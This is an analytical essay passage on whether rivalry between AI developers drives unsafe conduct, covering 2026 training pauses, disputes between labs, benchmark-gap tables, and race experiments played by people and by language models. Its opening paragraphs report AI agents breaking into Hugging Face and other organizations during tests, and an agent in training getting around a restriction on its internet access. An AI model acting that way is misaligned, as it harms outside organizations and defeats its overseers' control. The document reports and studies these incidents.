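OpenAI and Anthropic, the two closest rivals, both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several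 weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. This pause covered all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits. Anthropic, a close rival, released Claude Opus 5.5 that same month, while OpenAI held back.

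This suggests that a close race doesn't always make developers reckless. But the pauses followed embarrassing and possibly unlawful break-ins, which gave both companies reasons to stop regardless of what their rivals did. The August pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after restarting its largest run. Someone who thinks parity is dangerous could also argue that haste caused the break-ins, though nobody has shown this.

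Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, between the two OpenAI pauses. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Fudenberg and Koh also count Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI among Amodei's supporters. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed; according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own.

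Google, Meta and xAI were all about seven months behind the frontier in August, yet the heads of two of them supported pacing and the third did not, so distance from the frontier does not explain these replies. Voicing support for pacing also commits a company to little and can serve its interests. A slowdown would give followers time to catch up, and critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could protect the profits of established companies.

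### Disputes between developers

If closely matched companies are more hostile, their disputes should cluster at times when the gap between them is small. Four well-known disputes do not show an obvious pattern of this kind:

- In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models.
- In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service.
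- In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets.
- In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end its models' availability in the coding tool Cursor, because SpaceX, which also owns xAI, had bought Cursor.

The table gives the gap between the best released models of each pair at the time, using Epoch AI's scores.

| Dispute | Company ahead | Gap in points | Gap in months |
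|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and DeepSeek, copying | OpenAI | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, access | OpenAI | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| xAI and OpenAI, trade secrets | OpenAI | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI and xAI's owner, access | OpenAI | 7.8 | 6.7 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were much more closely matched in 2026 than when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its products in 2025. The disputes seem to depend more on what the companies had to fight over than on how closely matched they were. A company can cut off only a rival that uses its products, and xAI's complaint was about employees who had changed jobs.

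Disputes about copying require a gap in capability, since a company has little reason to copy a model that is no better than its own. Successful copying then narrows the gap. So if a researcher found that copying disputes were common among closely matched companies, the copying might have made the companies closely matched, rather than the close match causing the disputes.

These four disputes are too few to establish how parity affects conflict, and they include only disputes that became public. They do show why counting lawsuits would be a poor way to measure that effect.

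### Why the companies' record is hard to interpret

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has narrowed, widened and narrowed again, so it is possible to compare their conduct at different distances:

| Date | OpenAI's best score | Anthropic's best score | Gap | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2025 | 142.7 | 141.8 | 0.9 | Anthropic's pledge to pause is in force |
| Mid-August 2025 | 150.0 | 144.4 | 5.6 | The pledge is still in force |
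| Late February 2026 | 156.2 | 155.0 | 1.2 | Anthropic drops the pledge |
| August 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 0.8 | Both companies pause some work |

The first row counts against two simple readings of the table: that a narrowing gap weakens safety commitments, as the middle two rows alone would suggest, and that level rivals restrain themselves, as the last two alone would suggest. The companies were just as close in February 2025, and Anthropic kept its pledge.

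Much else changed over those 18 months. The best score rose by about 20 points, so the models became more useful and more dangerous. The companies' revenues grew, governments gave them more attention, and their agents broke into other organizations' computers. Any of these could have changed a company's conduct even if the gap had no effect. Gibler raised the same problem of confounding about states, but there are far fewer cases among AI developers.

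The eight companies in the first table form 28 pairs, but the pairs are not independent cases because the same events affect all of them. There is also no comparison group of similar companies without close rivals. The nearest substitute is the year GPT-4 led, but models were much weaker then and companies were only beginning to write safety policies.

If companies published how long they tested each model and which safeguards they changed before release, researchers could compare a company's releases when it was closely matched with rivals to its releases when it was not. This would control for anything constant about the company, but not for rising capability.

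### A race between people

An experiment can hold these other influences constant. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play two companies in a race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. They then saw each other's choice.

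Each player earns 1 point for the round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who is ahead in the race when it ends wins 100 points, and the players split the points if they are tied.

Choosing Unsafe carried a risk only for players who won or tied: they could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

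These rules put strong pressure on level players. Suppose that a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player can then expect these earnings:

| Unsafe choices in nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to break the tie and win the whole prize, because any lead wins, however small, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Choosing Unsafe is therefore worthwhile even at the highest risk, unless the opponent responds by choosing Unsafe too.

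Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The results supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions. Players did not act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The group with a 10 percent risk, which the researchers added later, seems to have chosen Unsafe more often than the other two. The statistical estimates and the discussion both support this, although one figure caption states the opposite.

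In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, the clearest result about competition was that players responded to each other. In one of the fullest models, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the article's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. The direction also changes with the previous round's choices. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the same estimates imply about 19 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead. In a simpler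 model that does not separate these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though chance could explain this.

The analysis also cannot show whether being level is especially dangerous. It fits a straight line from far behind to far ahead, so its estimate for level players must fall between those for the other two groups. To test parity, researchers would need to compare level races with races that have a gap in either direction, which they could create by giving some players a head start at random.

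Random head starts would also separate the effect of being ahead from players' willingness to take risks. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so players who like taking risks tend to end up ahead, and comparing leaders with followers partly means comparing bold people with cautious ones. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates do not isolate the causal effect of one round's choices on the next.

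### The same race between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the two-player game in August 2026 with seven language models, each playing against itself, and compared 420 records of their play with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most models varied much less from one race to the next than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

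Two of the models also played in races with three to five companies. In some of these, the prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe in each position:

| Model and prompt | First or tied for first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
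| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but only if the prompt did not encourage risk-taking. When the prompt described a risk-seeking executive, the model took more risks when it was ahead, again probably because frequent Unsafe choices had put it there. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. The description of the executive mattered much more than position. Across the models tested with the full range of descriptions, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

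These races do not isolate the effect of parity either, because they count companies tied for first as leaders. Adding competitors steadily increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it did not in these races. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies, so these results do not show the effect of that number alone.

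It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. The researchers tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. If the seven models make similar mistakes about who is ahead, they cannot respond sensibly to their position, and their choices reveal little about how close competition affects a developer.

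Both experiments also leave out the shared danger that makes an AI race different from other contests. A setback harms only the player who suffers it, and two players who both choose Unsafe earn more in each round than two who both choose Safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies restrain themselves because a disaster would hurt them both, and players in the experiments had no such reason for restraint.
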